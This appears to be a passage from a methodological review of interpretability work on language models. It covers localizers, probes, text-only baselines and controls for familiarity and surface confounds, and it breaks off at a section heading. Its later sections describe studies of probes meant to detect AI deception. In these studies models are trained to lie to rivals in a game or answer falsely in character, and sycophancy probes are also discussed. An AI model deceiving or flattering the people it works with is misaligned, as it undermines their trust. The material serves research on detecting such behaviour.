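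Those differences need not involve the ability to add. Both sets require addition, so a unit that contributes to it equally in both gets a t near zero. The comparison picks up whatever makes the hard sums different, including how activations change with difficulty in general. Larger numbers also have more digits, which some tokenizers split into more tokens.

The positive set in this comparison is also probably less familiar to the model. There are only 400 ordered pairs of numbers from 1 to 20, and the model has probably seen most of those sums many times. There are 10,201 ordered pairs of numbers from 100 to 200, and many of those sums will be rare in its training data.

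The models may not have had to do the arithmetic, because the example prompts that AlKhamissi and colleagues show include the answer, as in "Question: Solve 151 + 192? Answer: 343". A person usually has to concentrate more to solve a harder sum, but a transformer runs the same layers on every token whether the sum is hard or easy. A comparison that locates mental effort in people may therefore locate something different in a language model.

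### Grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence

A closer comparison changes as little as possible between the two inputs. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) defines a minimal pair as a grammatical string and an ungrammatical one that express the same message and differ by only one error. "The actresses stand" and "The actresses stands" are a minimal pair, but "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" are not, because the second string contains more than one error.

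Kryvosheieva and colleagues used BLiMP, which has 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, on seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They split each phenomenon's pairs in half and ran the localizer on each half. The two sets of selected units overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

A localizer might keep selecting the same units because their activations are unusually large. To check this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used only the grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap between the selected units fell to 1.03%, so the consistent result requires real grammatical labels. Like other random-label controls, this one doesn't rule out familiarity as an explanation.

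They then selected units on one half of the pairs and tested the ablated models on the other half. The average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Intervention | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 0.5% of units to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Setting 1% to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Setting 5% to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| Setting 1% to an average activation | 7.9 | 5.8 |

The selected units matter more in every row, but the difference is much smaller in the last two and varies between models. When the selected 1% were set to zero, Gemma-3-4B lost 20.9 points and Mistral 7B lost 12.7, while the other five models lost 3.9 on average, and DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost only 0.8. The phenomena with the most consistent units did not show the largest drops (the correlation was 0.16 and not significant). A unit's activation can differ reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences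 even if the unit has little influence on which one the model chooses.

On the same test, ablating the top 1% of units from the sentence/non-word comparison lowered Mistral 7B's score by about 22 points. This hurt grammar more than ablating units selected for specific grammatical phenomena, probably because it disrupts almost everything the model does with text.

Minimal pairs hold the topic, the message and nearly all the words constant. Kryvosheieva and colleagues didn't take full advantage of this, because they used Welch's t-test, which treats the two versions as unrelated sets. Suppose a unit's activation averages 0.1 higher on the grammatical version and varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 1,000 pairs, Welch's t is about 1.5. If the within-pair differences have a standard deviation of only 0.3, a paired test gives a t of about 10.5. The localizer can therefore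 miss units with a small but very consistent response to grammar.

### Ungrammatical text is also rarer

People write "the actresses stand" more often than "the actresses stands", so the grammatical version is usually more familiar. The model's probabilities can't be used to measure familiarity here, because BLiMP counts a model as right when it gives the grammatical version the higher probability.

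Counting how often text appears in the training data would be more useful. The BLiMP sentences come from templates and are often strange, such as "This hat disgusts that boy", so the training data probably contains neither the grammatical nor the ungrammatical version in full. But it will contain "that boy" far more often than "that boys". The difference is less obvious with an adjective, as in "this bad dishes", where "this bad" and "bad dishes" are both ordinary and only the three words together are wrong. A researcher could match pairs on the frequency of such short sequences, or compare units selected with and without the adjective.

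Some of the overlaps are evidence against the idea that the units simply respond to rare text. In one set of pairs, the error comes from changing a noun, and in another it comes from changing the determiner before it (a word such as "this" or "those"). The units selected using the two sets overlapped by 86%, which suggests that they respond to the mismatch between the determiner and the noun, whichever word was changed.

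The overlaps also depend on the kind of grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared agreement between a subject and its verb, between a determiner and its noun, and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the person it refers to. Units for one type of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with units for the others, but by only 6% to 8% with units for phenomena that don't involve agreement. If the localizer had mainly found a general signal for rare text, these figures should be closer together, since ungrammatical versions are rarer across all the phenomena. No unit was selected for all 67 phenomena, but one unit in Gemma was selected for 52 and could well be responding to surprising text of any kind.

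Kryvosheieva and colleagues also built a control for odd but grammatical text. They replaced a noun or verb in BLiMP's grammatical sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that the result was still grammatical. They then used the localizer to compare the original sentences with the altered ones. The units it found overlapped by 13.3% with the agreement units.

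They conclude that the agreement units mainly capture grammar. That seems reasonable, but the 13.3% overlap is well above chance and higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. So some of these units probably respond to unlikely wording in general. The frequency matching was also loose, since a replacement could be ten times rarer than the original word (one unit on the logarithmic Zipf scale).

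Nonce sentences, which are grammatical but combine words that make no sense together, could provide a stronger test. If the agreement units still distinguish right from wrong verb forms in such sentences, familiar phrases can't explain much of the difference. Kryvosheieva and colleagues excluded the nonce sentences from one of the extra datasets they used.

### Two correct inputs with different answers

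Another option is to make both inputs well formed and change a detail that affects the correct answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses this design for its 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. One arithmetic pair is "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". In one social pair, the model has to say how Ali feels after winning a competition in one prompt and after losing it in the other. The two prompts in a pair always have the same number of tokens, and the researchers kept only pairs where the model answered both correctly.

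They adapted the score that Duan and colleagues used, replacing the activation with its difference between the two versions of each problem:

score = sum of (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × slope

If a neuron has an activation of 1.5 on "86 + 15" and 0.9 on "86 + 16", and the slope of the preference for 101 over 102 is 0.2, the pair contributes (1.5 − 0.9) × 0.2 = 0.12. A neuron that responds only to familiarity should have nearly the same activation on both sums, so it contributes almost nothing.

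For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 1,500 neurons per task, two tasks would share about 343 neurons at the same-domain average and about 87 at the different-domain average.

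They then tested whether the neurons selected for one task mattered for another. While the model did the second task, they replaced those neurons' activations with the values those neurons had on the alternative version of the same problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they came from different domains. The evidence was weakest for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points and the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.074).

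Part of the large effect comes from the replacement method, which gives the model information pointing to the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the activations of neurons selected for formal reasoning tasks lowered accuracy on other formal reasoning tasks by 33 points, but setting them to zero lowered it by only 6.

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, since social problems mention people and feelings while physical ones mention objects. To check whether this could explain the neuron overlap, the researchers also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and compared the groups with the four domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best of four text-based measures scored 0.39, and one based on the model's own input embeddings scored 0.04.

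They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which could do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer grouping depends on ability as well as on the data. But GPT-2 Small is at least 190 times smaller than the other models and was trained on different text. A cleaner comparison would use one large model on tasks it can and can't do. For instance, OLMo-2-32B met the accuracy threshold on 35 of the 46 tasks, so the other 11 could be used for such a test.

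The model solved both versions of every pair, so differences in success can't explain the selection. But it could have memorised both answers, so the comparison can't distinguish competence from memory. Some pairs also still differ slightly in familiarity. In several logic tasks, the original version requires picking the right statement and the alternative requires picking the wrong one, which is probably a less common question.

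Using such similar pairs also limits which neurons the comparison can find. A neuron that detects addition problems has the same activation on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so it scores zero even if the model can't add without it. Comparing "86 + 15" with "86 - 15" would find that neuron, but might miss neurons that represent the individual digits.

This may help explain why some studies find a single language network and others don't. Comparing sentences with non-words can pick up anything common to ordinary text, while comparing "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet" mainly picks up how the model handles grammatical number. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* used comparisons like the second to look for the components and connections that support ten tasks in five models. The sets for different language tasks overlapped little, but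 the set for one language task could perform other language tasks better than tasks involving reasoning or facts.

A score can involve a comparison even when the researcher doesn't choose a second set of inputs. Multiplying a neuron's activation by its slope, as Duan and colleagues did, compares the activation with zero. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) used this score to find neurons for Chinese and English in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating the English neurons clearly harmed English more in only five. The results also depended on how importance was measured, and the only conclusion that held across measures was that most models have some language-specific structure.

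### What each comparison controls

| Comparison | What it holds constant | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and non-words | Number of words, and roughly the number of tokens | Familiarity of the words, where the last token falls, predictability, grammar and meaning |
| Sentences and scrambled sentences | The kinds of words | Familiarity of the word sequences, predictability, grammar and sentence meaning |
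| Jabberwocky and scrambled Jabberwocky | The kinds of words and non-words | Familiarity of the sentence pattern, predictability and grammar |
| Sentences and code or equations | Number of tokens | Type of text, vocabulary and exact familiarity |
| False-belief and false-photograph stories | Prompt format and the presence of outdated information | Mentions of people and thoughts, vocabulary and familiarity of the story type |
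| Hard and easy sums | Operations and prompt format | Size of the numbers, number of tokens, familiarity and difficulty |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical versions | Intended message and nearly all the words | Frequency of short word sequences, predictability and grammar |
| Original sentences and versions with one word replaced | Grammaticality, and roughly the length and frequency of the word | Meaning, plausibility and familiarity of the phrase |
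| Two solved problems with different answers | Format, number of tokens and success | The changed detail and the answer, plus any difference in how common the two versions are |

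## Measuring and removing surface differences between input sets

Even well-chosen comparison inputs differ in wording, and a classifier trained on activations can use any such difference. Simpler classifiers, run on the same inputs, can show how much the wording alone gives away. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports several of them for a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a written description conveys:

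| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 54.5% |
| Word counts, without the model | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe scores 53.6 points above guessing but only 9 points above the word-count baseline. A reader who saw only the first and last rows would greatly overestimate what the model's layers contribute.

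### Classifiers that use only the text

The usual text-only classifier turns each input into a list of word counts, gives less weight to words that occur in most inputs, and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. Researchers can't know in advance which difference in the text matters, so it makes sense to run several text-only classifiers and compare the probe with the best one. *Represented but misread* (2026) used four baselines, based on short strings of characters; words and word pairs; 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation; and the average input embedding.

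The wording of a question can reveal quite abstract properties of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into six levels of thinking, the lowest of which is recalling a fact. Word counts alone predicted the right level 73% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applied this check to probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. The probes used Qwen3-1.7B's activations at the end of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer. The text baselines used word counts, features such as length and the year mentioned, the subject area, and the intended difficulty of the question. The margins over the best baseline were:

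| What the probe predicts | Questions | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 784 | +2.4 |
| Right answer, only facts from before the training cutoff | 296 | +3.0 |
| Right answer, only obscure facts from before the cutoff | 153 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | +7.4 |

The first three margins are no larger than the variation between test folds. They also slightly favor the probe, because Kazei took the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines. So for this model, the activations add little or nothing to predictions of correctness based on the question alone. They do help predict refusals, which makes sense because the model itself determines whether it refuses, and its last layers have to produce the first word of its response.

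On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular subjects, the correctness probe beat the best baseline by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. This is good evidence that Llama's activations contain something the wording doesn't, but it could still be familiarity. A classifier trained on a few hundred questions can't identify a name as famous if the name never appeared in them, so a probe that responded only to fame would easily beat it.

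A poorly trained baseline also makes a probe look better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.904 when trained on about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.836 when trained on 500. Researchers with extra labelled text should train the baseline on it, even if the probe doesn't need it.

### The input embeddings

Embeddings place words with similar meanings close together, so a probe on them can succeed where word counts fail. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to tell positive adjectives from negative ones. None of the test adjectives appeared in the training prompts, but a probe on the embeddings still classified all 48 test prompts correctly. Accuracy stayed at or near 100% in every later layer, but this was no evidence of computation by the model, because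 the embeddings were already enough for the probe to succeed.

Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. After this change, neither the adjective nor the presence of "not" predicted the label by itself. The probe scored 50% on the embeddings, 73% at layer 4 and 100% by layer 8, so the layers must have combined the two words.

An increase like this shows that the layers add something, but familiarity can also cause an increase. For example, "Michael" and "Jordan" are both common words, so a model has to combine them before it can detect a famous name.

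The baseline embedding probe also has to use the average embedding of all the tokens. If it uses only the last token's embedding and every question ends in the same question mark token, its input will be identical for every question, so it will score 50% however different the questions are.

### Shuffled labels

A very flexible probe might fit any labels, even random ones. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tests this for a probe that predicts which option DeepSeek-R1 will finally choose on multiple-choice questions. The probe scored 88.0% with real labels and 28.2% with random ones, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A linear probe scored only 31.9% with real labels, so the extra flexibility helped and the control was worth running.

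How the random labels are assigned affects what the shuffle can detect. If every item gets its own random label and the test items are new, even a probe that memorises its training set will score at chance. A score well above chance then points to a leak, such as the same question appearing in both the training and test sets. A test for memorisation needs random labels that carry over from the training set to the test set. Hewitt and Liang, who proposed such control tasks in 2019, gave each word a fixed random label, so a probe that memorised these labels could do well when the words reappeared in new sentences.

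One shuffle of the labels is rarely enough. Leung reports that real accuracy exceeded shuffled accuracy by up to 73 points in the first experiment. Real accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the shuffled probe must have scored 27% or less in the layer with that gap, far below chance. When one direction dominates the activations, a chance imbalance in the shuffled labels can push the probe a long way towards the real labels or their opposite. Averaging over many shuffles removes most of this noise.

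Probes easily pass the random-label control when the two input sets differ in an obvious way. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes on three vision-language models separated prompts with an image from prompts without one at least 99% of the time, compared with about 48% when the labels were random.

### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

Localizers compare every unit in a model, so they can select units by chance if they don't correct for the number of comparisons. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that ran many tests without this correction found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

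Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI research has a broader version of this problem, since many of its methods give plausible results even on networks with random weights. They recommend repeating the whole analysis on randomly initialised copies of the network and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

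With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, so a trained network had to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly beat the random networks.

This result shows that above-chance probe accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned to represent sentiment. Random weights scramble the embeddings but mostly keep different words distinct, so a probe can still learn which words occur in positive reviews. BERT may still represent sentiment, since one random network that happens to score well is enough to make a layer fail, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

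The effect also appears in individual coordinates. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for coordinates that respond to particular concepts. The average score was 0.844 in Mistral 7B and 0.679 in an untrained copy, with chance at 0.5. The paper attributes the untrained copy's above-chance score to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers.

Researchers also have to decide what to randomise. To test whether Pythia-160m represents the locations of places, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The trained model's final layers outperformed this control, so they had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained. If the embeddings had also been random, the comparison could not have separated what the layers had learned from what the embeddings contained. In either version, the randomised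 layers have learned nothing about which names are common, so a probe that measures familiarity could pass this test as easily as one that measures competence.

### Deleting a suspected cue

If a researcher suspects that a particular phrase reveals the label, they can test this directly by deleting the phrase. But any deletion changes the activations, so they should also delete a random span of the same length and compare the results.

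Suppose all the questions a model can answer come from a quiz site and end with "Answer in one word." A probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on the original questions, 0.55 when that phrase is deleted, and 0.90 when four other words are deleted instead. The probe evidently relied on the phrase. If both deletions had lowered the score to 0.55, the probe might be sensitive to deletions in general. If neither had much effect, the probe doesn't depend on this phrase, though it may depend on another cue.

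Deleting the phrase only from the test questions shows whether the existing probe relies on it. Other differences often remain, and retraining the probe on cleaned questions can reveal them. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives an example from a set of old Project Gutenberg books. Researchers had used the set to test membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. The books outside the training data had been added to the site later, when its standard preface linked to files ending in ".html" instead of ".htm". Using such details, a classifier with no access to the model identified 55.1% of the training books while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The best published method that did use the model identified 18.8%. Using only the text of the books themselves, the classifier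 still identified 16.6%.

Some cues are part of the question. Deleting the year from "Who won Best Actor in 1968?" makes it unanswerable, so the old label no longer applies. The researcher could instead change the year and test the model again.

### The mirror problem: detecting familiarity without reading ability

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tests for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. The method trains a probe to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions that the model has not seen. This reverses the confound, because the probe is meant to detect familiarity, and ability is one of the things that could produce a false result.

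The method requires the two sets to be exchangeable. If the model has not seen the suspect questions, someone who reads only the text of an item should do no better than chance at saying which set it came from. Braun gives three ways to achieve this:

- **Random assignment before training.** The developer randomly splits a pool of questions and adds one half to the training data. This is the only method that guarantees exchangeability, but it requires control over training.
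- **A commissioned twin.** Someone writes new questions to match the old ones. GSM1k, for instance, imitates the GSM8K set of maths problems in how often people solve them, the number of steps, and the size of the answers. The match is only as good as the list of properties.
- **A held-out split of the same corpus.** The Pile has separate training and validation parts drawn from the same sources. In some of those sources the text changes over time, so each needs its own check.

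Splitting inputs by date doesn't remove surface differences, because topics and vocabulary change over time. WikiMIA, a popular test set for membership inference, compares Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages about events from 2023 onwards. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best published method that used a model identified 43.2% of the older pages. Without using a model, Das and colleagues identified 52.3% by looking for dates in the text and 94.7% with word counts.

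Even texts from adjacent months differ in the words they contain. Research preprints from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released in March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command for papers submitted to a conference with a March deadline.

Competence probes have the same problem if the "unable" set consists of questions about recent events. Text features alone, mostly the year, distinguished Kazei's questions about events after the cutoff from the others 94% to 95% of the time.

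### Reading activations before the answer

Under Braun's prefix rule, the probe uses only activations from the part of an item before the answer. Activations after the correct answer can reflect the probability the model assigned to that answer, which is close to measuring whether it would have got the question right. If the suspect questions were slightly easier, the probe could then separate the sets even without any contamination. Matching the sets for difficulty wouldn't solve this, because a model that has seen the questions will answer more of them correctly. The probe could succeed by detecting that higher accuracy, without giving independent evidence of its cause.

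A competence probe that reads activations after the answer can also use the answer's wording. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for flattering or overly agreeable responses with word-count classifiers run on the responses. For Gemma-3-12B, the classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, within 0.03 of the probes. A text baseline should therefore include all the text before the point where the probe reads activations.

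The prefix rule can't exclude ability entirely. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes can often predict success before the model starts to answer. A contaminated model's activations at the end of the question may already contain a signal that its answer will be correct, and Braun's probe could detect that signal.

### Correcting for surface differences, and the cost of the correction

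Subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's to correct for wording can produce false positives when the classifier has many features. In Braun's simulation with no contamination, this method wrongly reported contamination 3% of the time with 96 text features and 99% of the time with 1,200. The extra features made the classifier harder to fit, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe looked better by comparison. The same could happen to any competence probe whose text baseline has thousands of features and only a few hundred training items.

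Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Suppose it is 55% at an early layer, 58% in the middle and 61% at a late layer. Weighting these accuracies by −1, 0 and 1 gives a contrast of 61 − 55 = 6 points. Subtracting the same text baseline from all three leaves the contrast at 6 points, so it doesn't depend on how good that baseline is.

But surface differences may be easier to detect at some layers than at others. To estimate this effect, Braun splits the reference questions into two groups whose text differs about as much as that of the real sets. The model has seen neither group, so contamination can't explain any contrast between layers. If probes tell the two groups apart with accuracies of 55%, 57% and 59% across the layers, the contrast is 4 points, and subtracting it from the original 6 leaves 2.

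Braun ran six audits on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. In the two that used WikiMIA, a text-only classifier was right 86% of the time, and the probe's accuracy on the two unseen groups varied across layers by 12.6 and 29.1 points. In the four that used parts of the Pile, the text-only classifier was right 49% to 52% of the time, and the probe's accuracy varied by 2.7 to 3.9 points.

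Across the six audits, text-only accuracy and this variation had a correlation of 0.87, but that correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between WikiMIA and the Pile. Within the four Pile audits, the variation shrank slightly as text-only accuracy rose.

None of the Pile audits showed contamination, and Braun drew no conclusion from WikiMIA because its sets are not exchangeable. The strictest check used models with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers had deliberately added a random part of a benchmark to the training data, either 7 or 50 times. For each number of copies, Braun ran the probe on the full text of each item and on the question alone, for a total of four tests. One test with 7 copies gave p = 0.0075. The matching test with 50 copies gave p = 0.21, even though more repetition should leave a stronger trace.

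The correction was the weak point because it depends on how the reference questions are split. When Braun repeated the split eight times, the correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled-label results used to calculate p. The ratio was 1.31 for the apparently significant test. Including both sources of uncertainty makes the spread √(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65 times as wide and raises p to 0.0745.

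The method found no contamination, even in models known to have trained on the questions. This doesn't settle whether models have a general familiarity direction. In simulations, the test reliably detected an accuracy difference between the embeddings and the best layer only when it was at least about one to two points, so it could have missed a weaker signal. The result also doesn't contradict the recognition signals for famous names, which a model may have seen many thousands of times.

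### Filtering and matching

When text-only classifiers find a difference, the researcher can try to remove it by matching the sets on length, number of tokens, topic and format. This costs data. In this invented example, a model can answer 500 questions and can't answer another 500:

| Length | Can answer | Can't answer | Kept from each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Medium | 150 | 150 | 150 |
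| Long | 50 | 300 | 50 |

Matching on length leaves 500 of the 1,000 questions. Suppose that at every length, 80% of the questions the model can answer and 20% of those it can't come from quizzes, and the rest come from exams. Matching on format as well then leaves 320. The matched questions are also less typical, since long questions make up 10% of those the model can answer but 20% of those left after matching on length.

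Matching inputs on these properties can change what the study tests. Larger numbers have more digits and are harder to add, so matching sums on token count removes much of the range in difficulty. Matching names on token count tends to favour obscure people whose names consist of common words. If a model is good at geography and poor at chemistry, matching on topic changes the question to why it gets some geography questions right and others wrong. That may well be the better question, but the researcher has to state the narrower claim.

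Kazei's results show how much filtering can shrink a real dataset. Keeping only questions about facts from before the cutoff cuts the set from 784 to 296, and then keeping only the obscure ones leaves 153. At an accuracy of 70%, this raises the standard error from 1.6 percentage points to 3.7, which is larger than any of the margins for correctness. The first cut also removes all 147 of the model's refusals, so the remaining questions can't be used to study when it declines to answer.

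Two sets of inputs that match on average can still differ obviously in a few unusual items. Das and colleagues examined an image-caption dataset that included captions from outside the training data. The dataset's creators had translated these captions into English, then selected a subset that was hard to tell apart from the training captions on average. But a few training captions contained Russian letters, which were much rarer in the translated captions, or a special space that the translation program could not produce. Checking for short character strings like these identified 8.9% of the training captions at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the best method that used a model identified 2.5%.

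Changing the test split can reduce the influence of some surface differences without discarding items. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) built stories about blame and responsibility from templates covering eight types of situation. They trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth, which makes it harder for the probe to succeed by recognising a template. This split doesn't help with a cue that all eight types share.

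### When to abandon a comparison

A threshold for surface differences is easiest to set before seeing the probe's results. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) required the upper confidence limit of a text-only classifier's AUROC to be no higher than 0.55. All six comparisons between texts from different corpora failed, with AUROCs of about 0.95, while 9 of 12 comparisons between random splits of a single corpus passed. An earlier version of the rule had accepted a comparison with an upper confidence limit of 0.579 because its AUROC was not clearly different from chance.

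Small sets can't satisfy a rule like this. With 40 items in each set, even a text classifier that scores exactly 0.50 has a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 0.61. Lowering the limit to 0.55 takes roughly 180 items per set.

The rule suits sets that should be identical apart from exposure, but it is too strict for most competence probes. Hard questions are often worded differently from easy ones, so wording predicts which questions a model gets right. It is more realistic to require that the probe beat the best text baseline on the same held-out items, by more than the choice of layer and the variation between folds could produce. If it doesn't, even after matching, the comparison gives no reason to think the activations add anything.

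Matching doesn't work when the sets barely overlap. If the model can answer every question in the sets about events before 2024 and none about later events, no subset will separate ability from date. The researcher then needs new items, such as older questions that the model gets wrong and recent ones that it can work out.

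## Testing on inputs where the confound points the other way

A researcher who can't remove a confound can build a test set that reverses it. For example, language models usually give true statements higher probabilities than false ones, so a probe meant to detect truth could do well on ordinary examples by responding only to probability. If every true statement in the test set is improbable and every false one is probable, the probe's AUROC should be near 1 if it follows truth and near 0 if it follows probability.

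For a competence probe, the reversed set consists of unfamiliar questions that the model gets right and familiar ones that it gets wrong. The invented example with 400 questions has 40 of each. Neuron A, which responds only to familiarity, has an AUROC of 0 on these 80 questions, compared with 0.80 on all 400. The two groups still have to cover the same subjects. If the unfamiliar questions are all sums and the familiar ones are all about celebrities, a neuron that detects numbers will have an AUROC of 1.

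### Scores near 1, near 0.5 and near 0

A probe can respond to both truth and the confound:

score = a × truth + b × confound + noise

Here truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the confound is also +1 or −1. In ordinary examples the two agree, so the average scores of true and false statements differ by 2(a + b). In the reversed set they disagree, and the difference is 2(a − b). If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, three possible probes give these AUROCs:

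| a | b | Ordinary examples | Reversed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.002 |

A score near 1 on the reversed inputs shows that truth outweighs the confound, but the confound may still contribute. A score near 0.5 can mean that the two cancel out, or that the probe has stopped working on this kind of input. Testing the probe on items in the same format where truth and the confound agree will usually show which explanation is right.

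A score near 0 means that the probe follows the confound, but the activations may still contain information about truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B to play a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. The model earns rewards for telling an ally the true value and telling a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those examples can't separate them. On examples with rivals, where the model always lied, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value and, because the two labels are opposites there, 0.994 for the expected answer.

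A probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the 0.006 score alone doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. That probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. It may also have read a leftover copy of the value stated in the prompt.

Ordinary held-out examples can't reveal this problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained under the prompt in question with one trained under a different prompt. Both were right on every held-out example with an ally, but on the same examples with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

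### Lie detectors and role-play

Von Klinski and colleagues used reversed sets to test probes meant to detect when a model says something false. They had three models each answer their yes/no questions twice, which gave 8,916 responses. Each model answered once correctly, as a helpful assistant, and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. They counted the character's answer as a lie because it contradicted the answer the model gave consistently as an assistant across five samples per question.

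They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. On Llama 3.3 70B, most scored 0.86 to 0.94. But in these data, the system prompt, which tells the model whom to play, revealed every label. So they also made a version that places both answers after the character's prompt. The conspiracy theorist says in one example that the Moon landing was real, and in the other that the government filmed it in Hollywood. In this version, the true answer is less likely and breaks character.

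To find out which confounds mattered, they built three more sets:

- **Likelihood** (200 answers). The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, and most of the earlier answers are wrong. The next question is "Is 11 a prime number?" The false answer, "No", was more probable than the true one in every pair.
- **Persona belief** (200 answers). The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves the model free to disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief.
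- **Instruction compliance** (400 answers). The prompt demands a number in square brackets and asks for 7 + 6. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The AUROCs on Llama were:

| What the probe learned from | Ordinary persona data | Both answers in character | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
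| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
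| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes and no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three confounder tests. The probe in the second-to-last row scores 0.956 on the compliance test, which the others generally failed, but only because its predictions are inverted. It scores 0.196 on the ordinary data, and reversing its sign to correct that lowers its compliance score to 0.044. This is why a score on inputs with the confound reversed needs to be read alongside the score on ordinary data.

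The sets also overlap. A model told to use square brackets will rarely open with a round one, so the true answer in the compliance set is probably the less likely one too. But the chat-format statement probe scored 1.000 when likelihood was reversed and 0.105 when compliance was reversed, so likelihood alone can't explain its failure on the compliance set.

Placing an answer after a prompt that didn't produce it might make a probe err for other reasons. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 after the character's prompt. The answers were the same, so the context must have changed how the probe rated them.

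### Training data that break the correlation

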